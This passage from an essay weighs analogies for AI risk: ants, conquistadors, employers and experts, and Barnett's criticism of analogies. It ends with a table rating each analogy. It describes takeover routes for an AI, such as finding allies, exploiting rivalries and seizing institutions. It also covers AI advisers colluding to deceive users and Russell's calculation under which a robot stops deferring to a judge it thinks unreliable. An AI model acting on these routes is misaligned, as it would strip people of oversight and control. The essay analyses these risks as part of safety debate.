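| Anything that leaves the anthill unchanged | They take over other planets to protect the ants, who stay on Earth |
| Whatever the ants would want if they understood | A council sends some ants travelling at nearly the speed of light, although its members disagree about what the ants would want |

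The strict rules prevent the humans from giving the ants help they badly need, and the loose ones lead to results the ants could not have foreseen. The clearest example is the anteater farms, which the ants could not have forbidden because they have no concept of a farm. Even an AI that wanted to obey us might therefore have options that our instructions don't cover.

The mechanism requires a gap in understanding, not just in speed or skill. Conitzer acknowledges that AI may never be to us what we are to ants. It might be vastly better than people at engineering, for example, but still reason in ways that people could follow with help. Conitzer doubts some people's view that humans can eventually understand everything, if slowly, because physicists have used quantum mechanics for about a century without finding it intuitive. He imagines aliens who can predict the result of every experiment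 in ordinary mechanics but have so little feeling for it that they never think of the wheel.

People can also be consulted, unlike dogs and ants. A patient who knows nothing about anaesthetics can still consent to an operation, because the surgeon can explain the likely results in words the patient understands. A superintelligence could do the same if its plans affected things we already care about, such as our health or our children's freedom. Consultation would fail if the important consequences couldn't be described in human terms, or if we couldn't check the description. The analogies with dogs and ants are therefore good evidence that obedience is not enough when the gap in intelligence is very large, but they don't show how large the gap will be.

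### Cortés and Pizarro

In 1519, Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers. Two years later, he and his allies had captured the capital of the Aztec Empire, which ruled millions of people. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with fewer than 200 men. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI development, has used these conquests as precedents for an AI takeover.

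Steel, horses and guns were only part of the reason the Spaniards won. Tens of thousands of local allies, many from peoples who hated Aztec rule, did much of the fighting for Cortés, and smallpox killed a large part of Mexico's population during the war. The Inca Empire had just been through a civil war. Pizarro also gained a great deal by capturing the Inca emperor, because the state kept following his orders while he was a prisoner.

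The conquests are good evidence that a takeover would not require overwhelming strength from the start. An AI could also find allies, exploit rivalries between governments or companies, and gain control of institutions that people already obey.

The Spaniards were not more intelligent than the Aztecs and the Incas they conquered, so the conquests are not evidence of what greater intelligence can achieve. Disease did a lot of the damage, and AI would have no equivalent unless it made or obtained one. The conquistadors also came for gold and power, and the comparison would apply only to an AI with some comparable aim.

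These are also two of the most successful expeditions in history, and any estimate of how often a small force succeeds has to include the failures. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 400 people. Roughly 300 of them marched inland, and only four of those survived. The Mapuche of southern Chile resisted Spanish conquest for centuries.

Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, note that most colonised countries eventually became independent again. Colonised peoples could learn their rulers' methods and acquire their weapons, and they were often far more numerous. People might do the same with AI if progress levelled off. If a chain of successors kept improving, the gap would widen faster than people could close it.

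Unlike the gorillas, the conquered peoples did forced labour, much of it in silver mines. Their conquerors needed workers and had no machines to do the work. An AI would be in a similar position only if it could overpower people but still needed their work, a situation Bales calls the Goldilocks zone.

### Employers and experts

People often direct others who know more than they do. A company's owner can direct engineers whose software she doesn't understand, and a patient can refuse an operation that a brilliant surgeon recommends. Such cases are the best everyday evidence that a less knowledgeable person can stay in charge, and they contradict Hinton's remark that the mother and baby are the only example.

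The patient can control the surgeon without understanding surgery. She can get a second opinion, look up the hospital's record or sue if the surgeon is negligent. The surgeon wants to keep his licence and his reputation, and he couldn't overpower the hospital, the courts and the police. Grace and Young think similar checks could work on AI, since people could track which systems deserve trust and make AI systems compete for users, as they do with companies.

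Competition helps only if the advisers make different mistakes. Suppose that each of two AI advisers has a 10 per cent chance of giving dangerously bad advice. If their faults are independent, the chance that both do so is 1 per cent. If they are copies of the same model with the same fault, it may be close to 10 per cent. Several systems could also agree to deceive their users. A bad reputation helps people only if they survive the first mistake, and a court can't punish a system that nobody can stop.

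Grace and Young also give the less reassuring example of a child monarch. The child has official power, but the advisers are so much more competent that the child may find it hard to act in his or her own interests. People with very capable AI advisers could be in the same position, and unlike the child, they would not outgrow it.

Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* compares its approach to an employer's problem of getting an employee to act in the employer's interests. In Russell's view, a key difference is that a robot has no interests of its own. He proposes building machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, and which start out uncertain what those preferences are. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because their decision is evidence of what they want.

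Suppose a robot thinks that a plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of costing her 10. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 2:

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If it lets her decide, and she always stops the bad plan and allows the good one, the expected value is 6, because she avoids the loss. Now suppose she judges wrongly with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. The value of letting her decide is

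0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

The robot does better by letting her decide as long as she is wrong less than 40 per cent of the time. If she is wrong more often, it would by its own estimate serve her better by going ahead without asking. The robot's deference therefore depends partly on her being a good enough judge, and a very intelligent machine may conclude that she isn't.

Real employees usually also defer for other reasons, such as a contract or the threat of dismissal. Those reasons work because employers and employees have similar powers and need each other. The comparison is good evidence that control does not require equal expertise, but it weakens as a system gains the power to ignore courts, rivals and critics.

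### Are comparisons evidence at all?

*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* recommends a criticism by Matthew Barnett, who thinks people should largely stop relying on analogies in arguments about AI risk. He accepts that analogies can explain an idea, but says they often give the false impression that somebody has a detailed and credible model of how future AI will behave.

Barnett mainly objects that people choose comparisons for the feeling they produce. A writer who worries about AI may compare it to a baby chimpanzee, which is charming until it grows up and attacks its owner. Barnett asks why the writer didn't choose a golden retriever. The chimpanzee shows that a well-raised animal could become dangerous, but not that AI is more like a chimpanzee than a retriever. Hinton has used comparisons of both kinds. He has likened AI to a cute tiger cub that might want to kill you when it grows up, and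 he has also proposed that it should be our mother. Which comparison is apt depends on the system's goals, which neither comparison can establish.

Analogies are a problem for sceptics as well as optimists. Some critics call language models "stochastic parrots" because they reproduce patterns in text. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) accepts that developers literally train the models to do this, but argues that the phrase does not capture everything the models can do.

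A defender of analogies can answer that nobody has a superintelligence to study, so every forecast has to start from something else. Barnett himself extends current trends when he expects AI systems to fit into society as today's assistants do. Extending trends also assumes the future will resemble a known case.

Others try to strengthen the argument by collecting many precedents, such as Cortés, invasive species, revolutionary parties that seized the police and the newspapers, and banks so important that governments are afraid to close them. These cases look very different, so it is interesting if the same mechanism recurs. The banks, for example, show that people can lose the practical ability to shut something down even when it isn't intelligent.

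But a collection of disasters does not show how common disasters are. Suppose that in 200 encounters between a stronger and a weaker party, the stronger party took over in 30. A list of those 30 could look overwhelming, although the rate was only 15 per cent. Barnett sensibly suggests looking for all the relevant cases, whatever their outcome, before estimating the likelihood of a takeover, but people will still disagree about which cases are relevant.

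A single case can still refute a claim about what always or never happens. Some employers direct people who know more than they do, which refutes the claim that the less knowledgeable can never direct the more knowledgeable. The examples of elephants and moths cast doubt on the claim that the more intelligent species always dominates. A case can also suggest a mechanism to look for in real AI systems, such as the mistaken goal researchers found in the coin experiment. It can therefore be reasonable to start an argument with an analogy, though Barnett is right that the argument should not end there.

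The table rates each comparison by how well its mechanism carries over to AI.

| Comparison | Claims it bears on | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Gorillas | 3 and 4 | Weak evidence that people will lose control, but a strong illustration of domination if they do |
| Mother and infant | 3 and 4 | Weak evidence against Claim 3, because the infant relies on care. It shows that a dominant party can be kind |
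| Parents and cleverer children | 1, 2 and 4 | Some support for Claim 1, none for Claim 2, and weak evidence against Claim 4 |
| Evolution and contraception | 3 | Moderate support, especially for later successors that people supervise less closely |
| Dogs and ants | 3 | Strong support if AI thinks in concepts we can't grasp, and weak support otherwise |
| Cortés and Pizarro | 3 and 4 | Moderate evidence that a takeover can start from a small base, but weak evidence that one is likely. Supports forced labour only where people's work is still needed |
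| Employers and experts | 3 | Moderate evidence against Claim 3 for systems that courts and rivals can restrain, and weak evidence for superintelligence |
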